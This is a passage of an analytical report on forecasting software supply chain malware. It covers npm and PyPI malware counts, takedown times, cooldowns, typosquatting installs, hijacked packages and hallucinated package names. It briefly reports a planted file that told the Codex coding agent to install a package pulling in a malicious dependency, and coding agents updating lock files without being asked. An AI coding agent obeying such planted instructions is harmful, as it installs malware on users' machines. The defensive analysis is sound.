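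ReversingLabs says attackers moved to npm because it was slower than PyPI and NuGet to adopt better security controls. It points to mandatory two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and to trusted publishing, which lets a project release packages from its build system without a long-lived password.

That explanation is doubtful. Both measures make it harder to take over an existing project, but neither stops an attacker from opening a new account and uploading a new package, which is how most malware reaches PyPI. PyPI's 2025 review lists an automatic check for misspelled names when someone creates a project. That check is a more plausible explanation because it acts on new packages.

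The numbers don't fit displacement well either. PyPI's count fell by 684, while npm's rose by more than 5,400. Even if attackers had published all 684 of those packages on npm instead, they would account for only about an eighth of npm's increase. The two waves of the Shai-Hulud worm account for more, about 1,000 packages in total, but npm's count rose by at least 80% even without them.

The timing also counts against the idea that attackers moved from PyPI to npm. ReversingLabs' *The 2025 Software Supply Chain Security Report* (2025) had already recorded a drop of more than 85% in malicious packages on PyPI between 2023 and 2024, and had suggested the same controls as a cause. Most of PyPI's decline came a year before npm's surge. Between 2023 and 2024, simple typosquats on the open source platforms the firm follows also fell by more than 70%, which is hard to reconcile with a large move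 between registries.

PyPI's history suggests the simpler possibility that single waves dominate its numbers. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) shows about 500 removed projects in 2020, 27,000 in 2021 and 12,000 in 2022. Dependency confusion made up most of the 2021 figure. A fall of 684 is small compared with these swings.

The decline did not clearly continue into 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) found malicious packages growing at similar rates on npm and PyPI from January to mid-May 2026, partly because attackers published to both at once. The fall in 2025 may well be real, but a forecaster should not project it forward or treat it as a measure of two-factor authentication's effect.

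### Work out the growth rate

Sonatype (2026) announced a headline rise of 75% in open source malware for 2025 without stating the base. Sonatype's *2024 in Open Source Malware Report* (2024) gives a running total of 778,529 packages in December 2024. Adding the 454,648 from 2025 raises that total by 58% to 1,233,177, which is within 42 of the total Sonatype later published.

Sonatype's annual report of October 2024 gave a running total of 704,102, and 1,233,219 is 75% higher. The 75% in the headline is therefore most likely the growth between two running totals more than a year apart.

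A running total of malicious packages rises even when fewer new ones appear than the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sonatype Reports 156% Increase in OSS Malicious Packages* (2024) reports that 512,847 of the 704,102 packages came from the period since November 2023, roughly one year. Compared with that figure, the number of new packages fell by 11% in 2025.

The older totals are also inconsistent. Subtracting 512,847 from 704,102 leaves 191,255 packages for the whole period before November 2023, but Sonatype had reported 245,032 for 2023 alone, according to BetaNews' *One in eight open source downloads have known and avoidable risks* (2023). Sonatype has presumably revised or redefined the series since then, so growth rates that span those reports are unreliable.

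Advisories make a steadier series. They rose from 931 in Sonatype's 2021 to 2023 baseline to 3,430 in 2025. The middle of the baseline is 2022, three years before 2025, so annual growth is 54% (the cube root of 3,430 ÷ 931 is 1.54).

After removing mass campaigns, Sonatype found that the number of distinct malicious payloads (the harmful code itself) had grown by more than 50% since the same baseline, or roughly 15% a year over three years. Sonatype may be comparing the baseline with the whole period from January 2024 to May 2026. The midpoint of that period is a few months before mid-2025, which would raise the annual rate only to about 16%.

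The 54% rate is the relevant starting point for the question about Sonatype's advisories, because that question concerns the count before any exclusions. It is probably too high for the supply of malicious packages in the chain leading to compromises, because it includes mass-campaign packages that few people install. The 15% rate is probably too low for that supply, since attackers who reuse one payload under twenty names reach more people than attackers who use it once. Neither rate is adjusted for better detection or for overall growth in publishing.

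Steady growth over the three years is also an assumption. If advisories stayed near 931 until the end of 2023 and all the growth came in 2024 and 2025, the annual growth rate over those two years was 92%. Sonatype does say the acceleration began in 2024.

Sonatype has not published separate totals for 2024 or early 2026, but its other figures put an upper bound on them. It recorded 9,747 advisories between January 2020 and May 2026. Subtracting 2,793 for 2021 to 2023 and 3,430 for 2025 leaves a combined 3,524 for 2020, 2024 and the first five months of 2026. The 2020 number was small enough for Sonatype to leave that year out of its baseline.

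Steady growth of 54% a year would have produced about 2,220 advisories in 2024 and 1,940 from January to May 2026, for a total of 4,160. That is about 600 more than the remaining total allows. If 2024 matched its figure, early 2026 brought at most about 1,300 advisories, slightly below the monthly pace of 2025. If early 2026 matched its figure instead, 2024 had fewer than 1,600 and the count more than doubled in 2025. A forecaster who starts from 54% should therefore use a wide range that includes the possibility that growth had already stopped by the spring of 2026.

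## Measuring how long malicious packages stay available

A malicious package can do harm only while people can install it, so a forecaster next needs to know takedown latency, the time from upload to quarantine or removal. This includes the time it takes for someone to notice and report the package, and then for the registry to check the report and block the download. Even after that, copies can survive on mirror sites and in caches that the registry doesn't control.

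For two attacks in early 2026, on LiteLLM and on telnyx, a Python library for phone and messaging services, PyPI published how long the malicious packages were available before the first report and how long they stayed available after it. Both attacks followed from the Trivy compromise. The malicious axios release was uploaded to npm at 00:21 UTC. The technical analysis *axios npm supply chain attack* puts the first report at around 02:00 and the removal no later than 03:29.

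| Attack | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine or removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM (PyPI) | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx (PyPI) | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
| axios (npm) | About 1 h 39 min | About 1 h 29 min | About 3 h 8 min |

About half of each package's time online passed before anyone reported it. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers and can quarantine a package automatically based on them. It quarantined telnyx this way, but took 45 minutes longer after the first report than it did with LiteLLM, which 13 users had reported.

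The best statistics on a whole registry cover only the second part. In 2025, PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports, handling 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest in 4 days. These times start at the report, so they understate exposure, sometimes greatly. Ohm and colleagues describe jeilyfish, a package that stole login keys and stayed on PyPI for a year, from 11 December 2018 to 12 December 2019. PyPI deleted it on the day somebody reported it, so PyPI's 2025 method would have recorded a response within 24 hours.

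### From months to hours

Ohm and colleagues studied 174 malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019. The packages had been available for an average of 209 days before a public report, with a median of 67 days. The longest case, a version of the npm package rpc-websocket, stayed available for 1,216 days after somebody took over the abandoned project.

Those figures are probably too high for malicious packages in general. The researchers identified 469 packages but could obtain the code of only 174, often from mirrors and archives, which were less likely to have a copy of a package removed within hours. Also, 157 of the 174 packages belonged to 21 clusters of related packages, so the sample has only 38 independent cases if each cluster counts once.

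*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the time from release to discovery for 861 PyPI packages. Discovery took more than two months for 28% of them, and one package, pyscrapy, went unnoticed for five years.

Attacks on popular packages end much sooner. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. Among these, registries pulled malicious versions of axios, Solana web3.js, ua-parser-js and Ledger Connect Kit within hours. The malicious versions of chalk, a library for colouring terminal text, were online for about two hours in September 2025.

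Most of the packages in the 2020 study were new typosquats, while the recent examples are hijacked packages with millions of users, so the figures of 67 days and 3 hours do not show a trend. New packages can still last for months. heise online's *Infostealer for Windows, macOS and Linux found in ten packages on npm* reports that ten malicious packages had been available since early July 2025 and were still there on 28 October. SecurityWeek's *136 NPM Packages Delivering Infostealers Downloaded 100,000 Times* also describes a second operation, with 126 packages, that had been running since August.

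The distinction matters for the 2027 question on whether the median latency for hijacked packages will be under three hours. Removal took about 2 hours for Chalk, about 2.5 for LiteLLM, and between 2.9 and 3.3 for axios, depending on which source's removal time is used. These cases would put the median just under three hours. But the question covers every hijacked package with an OSV entry, and obscure ones tend to take longer to remove, so the median will probably be higher than these well-known cases suggest.

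### Installs during the window

The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for 152 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them, or about 783 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, about 1,700 a minute. Dividing 783 by 1,700 implies that 46% of installs took the newest version. This gives a formula for other attacks:

exposed installs = installs per minute × share that take the newest version × minutes available

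For LiteLLM the formula returns 119,000 by construction. It becomes useful when the forecaster changes an input.

| Scenario | Installs per minute | Share taking the newest version | Minutes available | Exposed installs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM as it happened | 1,700 | 46% | 152 | 119,000 |
| Online for as long as telnyx | 1,700 | 46% | 222 | 174,000 |
| Quarantine ten minutes after the first report | 1,700 | 46% | 89 | 70,000 |
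| Half as many installs take the newest version | 1,700 | 23% | 152 | 59,000 |
| A tenth as popular, online for a day | 170 | 46% | 1,440 | 113,000 |

A compromised package with a tenth of LiteLLM's users would expose almost as many installs if it stayed available for a day. Handling reports faster has a limited effect, since quarantining LiteLLM immediately after the first report would still have left about 62,000 exposed installs.

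The share is the least certain input. The range of 15 to 20 million weekly installs alone puts it anywhere from 39% to 53%. The attack also happened on a Tuesday, when automated builds probably run more often than the weekly average. If the normal rate at that hour was 2,200 installs a minute, the share was 36%. FutureSearch's count of 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, or 1,022 a minute, would raise the share to 60%. Coding agents could raise or lower the share, since some update lock files without being asked and others choose old versions.

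Sources also disagree about how long the malicious release was available. LiteLLM's warning covered 5.35 hours, more than twice PyPI's figure, perhaps as a precaution. Using PyPI's figure lowers the chance that a monthly lock-file refresh would have picked up the release from 0.7% to 0.35%, so GitGuardian's case still clearly counts as AI-mediated.

For a new malicious package, the share is effectively 100%, because it has no earlier, clean version that users could install instead. A low install rate limits its exposure.

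### Packages that nobody has found or removed

The MALFEX campaign shows how long the slow cases can last. *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one person appears to have published 12 npm packages since August 2023, eight of which researchers flagged as malicious. Those eight infected Windows machines with programs that steal passwords or give an outsider remote control.

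One package, function-flag, accounts for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. It appeared in July 2024, so it averaged about 46 downloads a day. The malicious LiteLLM versions reached the same total in 48 minutes.

*MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data* (Ahmed, 2026) reported the campaign on 30 September 2026. A week later, function-flag and two other packages were still live. One of the other two was function-color, which a planted file contained instructions for Codex to install. function-color contains no malware itself but lists function-flag as a dependency. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) notes that advisories did not cover all of the malicious packages, so a dataset built from advisories would miss some.

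The package function-flag had not yet been removed on 7 October, so a forecaster collecting removal times that day would have had none for it. Dropping the package would exclude one of the longest latencies on record, and treating 7 October as its removal date would understate that latency. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can handle such incomplete records. It estimates a function S(t), here the share of malicious packages still available at time t after upload.

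Suppose a forecaster has records of ten packages. Registries removed seven, after 2 hours, 3 hours, 4 hours, 1 day, 5 days, 30 days and 120 days. The other three were still online when data collection ended, at ages of 20, 300 and 800 days. The median of the seven removal times is 1 day, but it excludes the three packages still online, all of which had lasted longer than that.

The Kaplan–Meier method starts with S = 1 and, at each removal, multiplies S by the fraction of packages under observation that remained. The first removal leaves nine out of ten, so S falls to 0.9, and after the fifth, on day 5, it is 0.5. The package aged 20 days then leaves the calculation because nobody knows what happened to it afterwards, so four remain under observation. The removal on day 30 brings S to 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375, and the one on day 120 brings it to 0.375 × 2/3 = 0.25. The median is now 5 days instead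 of 1, and a quarter of the packages last more than 120 days.

The area under this curve is the average time online. Over the first 90 days, it is 38 days per package, and nearly 60% of that falls after day 30. Exposed installs depend on this average, so a few packages discovered late can matter more than the median.

A package also enters the data only when somebody discovers it, and Kaplan–Meier doesn't correct for this. Suppose attackers upload 100 malicious packages on one day. Researchers find 50 within a day, 20 more within 90 days, 20 more within a year and the last 10 later. After 90 days the records hold 70 packages, 71% of which were found within a day. After a year that share is 56%, and it reaches the true figure of 50% only when all 100 have been found. Recent uploads therefore seem to have shorter latencies than older ones, even when detection hasn't improved.

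A forecaster can correct part of this by working in stages:

1. Take uploads that are at least 90 days old. Of the packages found within 90 days, 50 out of 70 were found within one day.
2. Take uploads that are at least a year old. Of the packages found within a year, 70 out of 90 were found within 90 days.
3. Multiply the two fractions. The result, 50/90 or 56%, is the share of one-day discoveries among packages found within a year.

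New data can update the first fraction without making detection look faster than it is. The estimate is still too optimistic because it leaves out the ten packages that took more than a year to find.

Popular packages are removed sooner, so they need their own curve. A single curve for all packages would repeat the averaging error from the first section. Separate curves for hijacked and new packages are a reasonable minimum. With enough records, a forecaster could use a Cox regression, which estimates how much a factor such as popularity raises the chance of removal in any given hour.

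### Copies that outlive the original

Removing a malicious package from its registry doesn't always end the exposure. The clearest evidence comes from the programming language Go. Developers usually host Go projects, called modules, on GitHub, but Go's tools normally download them through a proxy run by Google. The proxy keeps copies so that developers can repeat old builds exactly, even if the original disappears.

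*Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) traced a 2025 campaign whose operators copied legitimate modules, added malware and republished them under new accounts. It found 2,289 malicious versions. In June 2025, the GitHub repositories for 74 of these were already gone, but the proxy still served all 74 in July.

The 74 show that copies outlast a removal, but the paper's headline figure of 99.4% is weaker evidence of this. Of 1,586 versions whose repositories had gone by August, the researchers had downloaded 1,577 through the proxy. They did so in July, when some of those repositories may still have been online, and did not try again after August. The figure therefore measures how many versions had reached the proxy. Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions after the researchers reported them, so the proxy can be cleaned if somebody supplies a list.

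PyPI has a similar problem with mirrors, which copy its packages at intervals. Some mirroring software doesn't remove packages when PyPI does. Guo and colleagues found 1,661 of 2,035 malicious packages, or 82%, on a mirror run by Tsinghua University in China. That percentage is inflated because the researchers had used the same mirror to collect packages that PyPI had already deleted, but anyone could still install the 1,661 packages from it.

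Guo and colleagues examined download records for 861 packages. For 72% of them, the time from discovery to the last download was longer than the time from upload to discovery. A single late download, possibly by a researcher, is enough to put a package in that group. The figure shows that copies could still be downloaded after discovery, but it is weak evidence of how many people they harmed. A forecast should give mirrors a separate time online and a separate, much lower install rate.

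### Waiting before installing

Registries remove most malicious versions of popular packages within hours, so users can avoid most of them by waiting to install new versions. A cooldown makes an installer ignore package versions published within the last few days. A three-day cooldown protects against the share of malicious versions removed within three days, which is 1 − S(3 days).

William Woodruff, a programmer who has worked on PyPI's security features, argued for cooldowns in November 2025. Eight of the ten prominent attacks Woodruff examined had a window of under a week. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) quotes Woodruff's estimate that cooldowns would reduce exposure by 80 to 90%.

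Ten cases can't support such a narrow range. Even if they were a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. They were also attacks that somebody had noticed and publicised, which favours short windows. The estimate may be fair for hijacked popular packages, but it doesn't apply to malicious packages in general. The newest version of function-flag dates from August 2025, so it would pass any ordinary cooldown.

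Some critics doubt the whole idea of dependency cooldowns. In *on dependency cooldowns*, the blogger insanitybit (2025) agreed that cooldowns are easy but did not accept that they are a real solution to malicious dependencies. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* rejects the premise that open source moves too fast. More specific objections concern security fixes, patient attackers and the people who install first.

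A cooldown also delays releases that fix vulnerabilities. One reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that language models now make it quick to work out what a release fixes and write an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it. The usual reply is to exempt security updates, as the update bots Dependabot and Renovate do by default. That helps only if somebody has labelled the release as a security fix. An attacker could try to apply the same label, although another reader doubted that attackers would want the attention a vulnerability report brings. The risk of waiting also varies between users. If attackers can probe only 1% of websites a day, a week's delay gives an ordinary site about a 7% chance of an attack, but a prominent target may be among the first they try.

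**Patient attackers.** GitHub concedes that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor, a maintainer who sabotages the project or a compromised build system. Attackers could adapt by writing malware that stays inactive for a week. Waiting for victims to report a problem would then fail, but a scanner that analyzes the code might still detect the malware.

Paterson (2026) objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns treat everyone else as unpaid testers, and that nobody would find the malware if everyone waited to install new releases. Woodruff replied in carlana's forum thread on the piece that security firms with a financial interest in finding malware had detected the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, and that timely discovery had not required victims. LiteLLM is a poor example, since PyPI says that the 13 user reports sped up its response. Scanners may well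 have found the malware without those reports, but perhaps not in 79 minutes.

Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry accepts a release but waits a few days to distribute it. Scanners could examine the release in the meantime, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would spot a release they hadn't made. Stolen publishing credentials would then be less useful to attackers. Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from people used to it. Neither npm nor PyPI has adopted a queue for all releases, so a forecast for 2027 has to rely on cooldowns.

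*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular code repositories that used Dependabot and found that only 135 of them, or 9%, had set a cooldown by 30 April 2026. Seven days was the most common delay, and none of them had dropped the feature entirely. Adoption rose fastest in March and April, around the time of the axios attack. The most common known trigger for adoption was a warning from a tool that checks configuration files.

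Dependabot now waits by default at least three days before proposing an update that isn't a security fix, according to a GitHub notice that Willison (2026) quoted in *dependency-cooldowns* on 14 July. But of the 9,165 popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues checked for a Dependabot configuration, only 1,529 had one. The default also covers only Dependabot's own proposals, so a person or agent who runs `npm install` is protected only if the installer has a cooldown too. npm added that option in February 2026 and pip a few months later, but users of both have to switch it on.

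A forecaster can account for cooldowns by reducing the share of installs that take the newest version. If cooldowns covered 30% of those installs, an attack like the one on LiteLLM would expose about 83,000 installs instead of 119,000, assuming the registry acts as quickly as before. If having fewer early users delayed reports and the package stayed available for 217 minutes instead of 152, the number of exposed installs would return to about 119,000, all by people without a cooldown.

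## Measuring how often deceptive packages get installed

An attacker who hijacks a popular package gains its existing users, but a new malicious package has to attract its own, usually with a name that people mistake for another package's. Typosquatting success is the number of real installs per malicious package, counting each machine once and excluding any machine or build system set up to study malware. Registries don't publish this number, and the download counts they do publish are nearly always higher.

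### What a download count includes

Mirrors download each new release to copy it, and security firms' scanners download it to inspect it. Automated builds may download it again on every run. If a project has a misspelled name in its list of dependencies and builds 20 times a day, that one victim can produce 600 downloads a month. Such misspellings are common. Bagmar and Saraf found *tdqm*, a misspelling of the popular package tqdm, in more than 960 dependency files on GitHub.

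Attackers can also inflate download counts to make a package look popular. Swierzy et al. (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, point to an existing tool that does this for npm packages. They also see no clear connection between a project's recent downloads and the number of systems that use it.

PyPI's logs record the program used for each download, which helps separate bots from developers. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), which tested whether signs of popularity attract users, excluded known bots such as Bandersnatch, PyPI's official mirroring program. It also compared medians because the means were too volatile. Excluding bots this way only works when they identify themselves, so a scanner that runs pip is counted as a developer.

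Low download rates are also weak evidence of real installs. According to *SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020), a package with fewer than 350 downloads a week may have no real users. Some packages with large totals fall below that rate. The 37,419 downloads of function-flag came to only about 320 a week. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on malware detection, mentions a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times between March 2021 and November 2024, or fewer than 200 times a week. Both packages may have had many victims, but their download totals can't show it.

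### The Tschacher experiment

Counting the machines on which a package ran avoids most of these problems. Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, did this for a bachelor's thesis. Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* reports that Tschacher uploaded packages under 214 deceptive names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. An algorithm generated 166 of the names as typos. The packages were harmless, but each sent basic information about the machine to a university server and showed the user a warning.

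Between early November 2015 and late January 2016, 17,289 distinct hosts ran the code 45,334 times. That averages 81 hosts per package and 2.6 runs per host.

Later papers often cite the larger number without this distinction. Bagmar and Saraf describe it as 45,334 installations in two weeks. Edge (2016) reports in *Typosquatting in package repositories* that the experiment's two phases lasted roughly two months in total. A forecaster using Bagmar and Saraf's description would expect about 3,240 victims a day, eleven times the 290 new hosts a day that the original figures imply.

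Edge reports 15,221 IP addresses for PyPI, 1,631 for RubyGems and 525 for npm. These add up to 88 more than the 17,289 hosts, probably because some addresses installed packages from more than one registry. An address is only a rough stand-in for a machine, since a whole office can share one and a laptop can use several. The two reports also differ on the share of installs with administrator rights, which let a program change almost anything on a computer. Edge reports 43% and Help Net Security around 50%, but one figure may describe hosts and the other runs.

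Most of the hosts look like real victims. About 32% ran Windows and 24% were Macs, while scanners and automated builds mostly run Linux. In the download records of Guo and colleagues, Linux accounts for 77%. The comparison is rough because the studies are years apart and a single package dominates the later study's data, but it is consistent with download counts including a lot of automated traffic. Very few people visited the web page that explained the experiment, so most users probably never noticed their mistake. Typosquatting victims are therefore unlikely to report a package quickly.

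The average of 81 hosts is probably too high for a typical malicious package today. Tschacher's program also searched the command history of some machines for other wrong names people had typed. Tschacher registered some of these names in the second phase, with good results, including *urllib2*, which is part of Python itself, and *scikit*, short for scikit-learn. PyPI began blocking new packages named after Python's built-in modules in 2017, as LWN reported, and now checks for misspellings too. The average also comes mostly from PyPI, whereas most new malware now appears on npm, where Tschacher had far fewer victims.

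### Most packages reach almost nobody

In Guo and colleagues' records of 861 malicious PyPI packages, 39% had passed 100 downloads before discovery and 6% had passed 1,000. One package, *request*, whose name is one letter short of the popular package *requests*, had 6,061,233 downloads. That package alone brings the mean to at least 7,040 downloads, although the median is at most 100.

The study's download totals are inconsistent. The total is about 5.3 million when calculated from its count of source code downloads, which is fewer than *request* had alone, but 8.4 million when calculated from its count of Linux downloads. The study also reports that pip made 81% of the downloads and mirroring programs only 5%, but these percentages mainly describe *request* because it accounted for most of the downloads.

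More recently, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tested a malware detector on PyPI between March and June 2024. It found 219 new malicious packages with 39,420 downloads, an average of 180 each. Many of these downloads were probably automated. The package *bussardweg4av3*, whose name nobody would type by accident, had 106 downloads, almost as many as the 108 for *booto3*, a believable misspelling of Amazon's boto3 library.

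Among the paper's examples, *builderknower2* had the most downloads, at 3,137, but it also went through as many as 19 versions. That is about 165 downloads per version, which is unremarkable. A forecaster would expect downloads to rise with the number of releases if mirrors and scanners fetched every release.

The 219 packages had 287 versions in total. If each version received 106 automatic downloads, as *bussardweg4av3* presumably did, about 30,400 of the 39,420 downloads were automatic. That leaves about 9,000 real downloads, or 41 per package. With 137 automatic downloads per version, almost none would be left. The average number of real installs could be between nearly zero and about 40, and repeated builds would lower it further. Researchers could narrow this range by uploading harmless packages with random names at the same time and subtracting their downloads.

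A few names attract far more downloads. Bagmar and Saraf note that *sklearn*, a harmless placeholder on PyPI, had about 1.77 million downloads in 30 days from people who wanted scikit-learn. Many were probably repeated builds, but an attacker who held a name like that would have reached a great many machines.

With a distribution this uneven, the mean and the median can support opposite forecasts. Suppose attackers publish five packages each year:

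| Year | Real installs of the five packages | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4,000 | 4 | 803 |
| 2 | 10, 15, 20, 25 and 500 | 20 | 114 |

The median rises fivefold, which suggests that deception is working better and installs will grow, but the mean falls by 86%, which suggests the opposite. Forecasting compromises requires the mean, because multiplying it by the number of packages gives total installs. However, the mean here depends almost entirely on one package each year, so its fall may be due to chance.

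Estimating ordinary packages and rare hits separately is safer than using a single expected value, which hides how widely total installs can vary. Suppose each package has a 99% chance of getting 10 installs and a 1% chance of getting 4,000. The expected total for a batch of 100 packages is about 5,000 installs. But the batch has a 37% chance of containing no hits, for a total of 1,000 installs, a 37% chance of containing exactly one, for about 5,000, and a 26% chance of containing more.

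In the same model, AI would add about 4,000 installs to the expected total if it doubled the chance of a hit, compared with about 1,000 if it doubled the installs of every ordinary package.

### From misspellings to plausible names

Sonatype's *Beyond Typosquatting Attacks* states that only 9% of malicious packages used traditional typosquatting alone. That is a share of the 4,309 packages the firm had already classified as imitating a trusted project, not of all malware. *Beyond Typos*, a PDF edition of the same research, breaks the names down further. Misspellings make up 8.5%, while 43.6% add a suffix to a trusted name, as in *react-plugin*, and 14.1% add a prefix, as in *auth-express*.

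These figures describe what attackers upload, not what people install. Misspellings could account for much more or much less than 9% of real installs.

Attackers have also long used plausible names that aren't simple misspellings. In *typosquatting in package managers* (2025), only 18 of 40 past typosquats were within two edits of the name they imitated, where an edit is roughly one changed, added or missing character. LWN's article describes 24 past attacks on PyPI that relied on confusion instead of misspelling, and in 17 of them the deceptive name was at least three edits from the real one. Some cases may appear in both counts.

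In Sonatype's data, however, "targeted" advisories made up 2 to 4% of the classified total each year from 2021 to 2024, then 47.3% in 2025. Their number rose from 28 in 2023 to 1,576 in 2025.

Sonatype acknowledges changes in its classification, which probably explain part of this jump. The PDF edition of its report describes the same 47% as packages that impersonate trusted software. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found that most of its 219 packages from the spring of 2024 imitated the names of legitimate ones. Although that sample covered only PyPI, the finding is hard to reconcile with a share of 4% or less for the whole year, unless Sonatype's label was much narrower then.

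Sonatype's quarterly counts of malicious packages that imitate React, ESLint and Tailwind, three tools for web developers, allow a rough estimate of growth. The total for the second through fourth quarters rose from 193 in 2024 to 564 in 2025, a 2.9-fold increase.

Suppose Sonatype issued 2,000 advisories in 2024, which is consistent with its published totals. At most 4% of them, or 80, were labeled "targeted". If targeted attacks really grew 2.9-fold, about 540 of the 2024 advisories, or 27%, would have met the 2025 definition. The change in definition would then explain about 460, or nearly a third, of the recorded increase of roughly 1,500.

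These three families of packages may not be typical, and the counts are of packages, not advisories. Attackers may also have moved to other targets, in which case real growth was faster than the counts show. Still, a rise from about a quarter to just under half is a more believable starting point than one from 4% to 47%. Growth may have slowed, too. The three families had 127 imitations in the first quarter of 2026, up from 87 a year earlier but down from 233 in the previous quarter.

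The PDF edition also gives 4,001 advisories for 2025, while the web page gives 3,430. These counts differ by 17%, so anyone forecasting Sonatype's total for 2027 needs to know which one the firm will continue. Sonatype's headline gives a 75-fold increase in targeted advisories, but its own numbers rise from 28 to 1,576, a 56-fold increase.

The shift towards plausible names matters for AI assistants, which correct obvious misspellings reliably but sometimes accept a believable variant.

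### Why hijacked packages need their own base rate

In September 2025, an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other popular packages. *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, reports that 99% of cloud environments already contained at least one of the targeted packages. The malicious code reached at least 10% of cloud environments in the roughly two hours before npm removed it.

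That 10% measures how far the code spread, not how many machines it compromised. The code sat inside website files and ran in visitors' browsers, where it tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. Many of the environments that contained it may never have run it, and Wiz says the attackers reportedly stole very little.

The malicious axios release ran its malware during installation, so its figures are closer to a count of compromises. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reports that about 80% of cloud and code environments used axios and that the malware ran in 3% of "affected" ones. That is about 2.4% of all environments if "affected" means every environment that used axios, and less if it means only those that received the malicious version.

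Other sources confirm that the attack had a wide reach but don't give a total. UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* reports that the security firm Huntress saw at least 135 machines among its partners' customers contact the attacker's server. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that Google helped affected customers in at least 13 countries and 15 industries.

The formula for exposed installs gives a rough size for the axios attack. Wiz and Google both put axios at about 100 million downloads a week, or 9,900 a minute. Datadog Security Labs says only "over 3 million", which looks outdated. At the higher rate, users and build systems would normally install axios about 1.8 million times in the roughly 184 minutes before the compromised release was removed. If just 1% of those installs took that release, about 18,000 were exposed. Matching that would take more than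 450 deceptive packages with 40 real installs each.

Hijacked packages don't always get many downloads. AWS attributes the chalk and debug attacks, with medium confidence, to the same group as the axios and typo-crypto attacks. Few people downloaded typo-crypto, probably because it had fewer existing users than the other packages. A base rate for hijacks should therefore separate popular packages from obscure ones.

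Using one average install rate for hijacked and deceptive packages can produce a badly wrong forecast. Suppose one year brings 1,000 deceptive packages with 40 installs each and two hijacks with 20,000 each, for 80,000 installs and an average of about 80 per package. The next year, the number of deceptive packages doubles to 2,000 and only one hijack occurs. Multiplying 2,001 packages by the pooled average gives a forecast of about 160,000 installs. Using separate rates gives 80,000 from deceptive packages and 20,000 from the hijack, for a total of 100,000.

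Keeping two base rates requires a rule for sorting the records. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks since 2018 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The cases come from public write-ups, so 12 in eight years is not a base rate. The paper's census of npm advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 is a more useful model. It counts a package as attacked if at least three apparently clean versions appeared 30 days or more before the first malicious one, and if npm removed a malicious version. It groups three or more packages into a single wave if their first malicious versions follow one another within 72 hours, so that a worm doesn't count as hundreds of incidents.

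AWS describes some attackers who publish a useful package of their own and maintain it for weeks or months before adding malware. The census rule can classify such a package as hijacked, although nobody took it over. It belongs with the deceptive packages, because the attacker started with no users and had to attract them.

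## Estimating what hallucinated package names add

The install counts so far concern names that people mistake for another package's. Slopsquatting depends instead on names that language models invent. Since nobody counts compromised machines directly, a forecaster has to build an estimate from the steps of the attack. An article published by USENIX, an association for computing research, describes most of them:

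1. A model invents a package name while answering a request for code.
2. That model, or another one, gives the same name to other users.
3. An attacker publishes a malicious package under the name.
4. The package stays online until one of those users receives the name.
5. The user, or a coding agent, installs it.

As a formula:

installs = invented names × share registered with malware × installs per day × days online

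The second step affects the installs per day, because a name that models repeat often sends more people to the package.

### How often models invent names

The standard reference, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025), analyzed 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The study found 205,474 distinct invented names. Small models invented packages especially often at the time. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin et al., 2025) found at least one invented package in 46% of the Python answers from Granite 3.0, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 3.5% of those from GPT-4o.

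Those figures are now out of date. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the questions from the Spracklen study to five newer models in April 2026 and analysed 199,840 answers. The roughly 40,000 questions ask for Python or JavaScript code. About half come from the programming site Stack Overflow, and language models wrote the rest.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Requests refused |
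|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

All five models, including DeepSeek V3.2, the only open one, invent package names about as rarely as the best commercial models of 2024 did. Churilov warns, though, that smaller open models may still invent names as often as they did in 2024.

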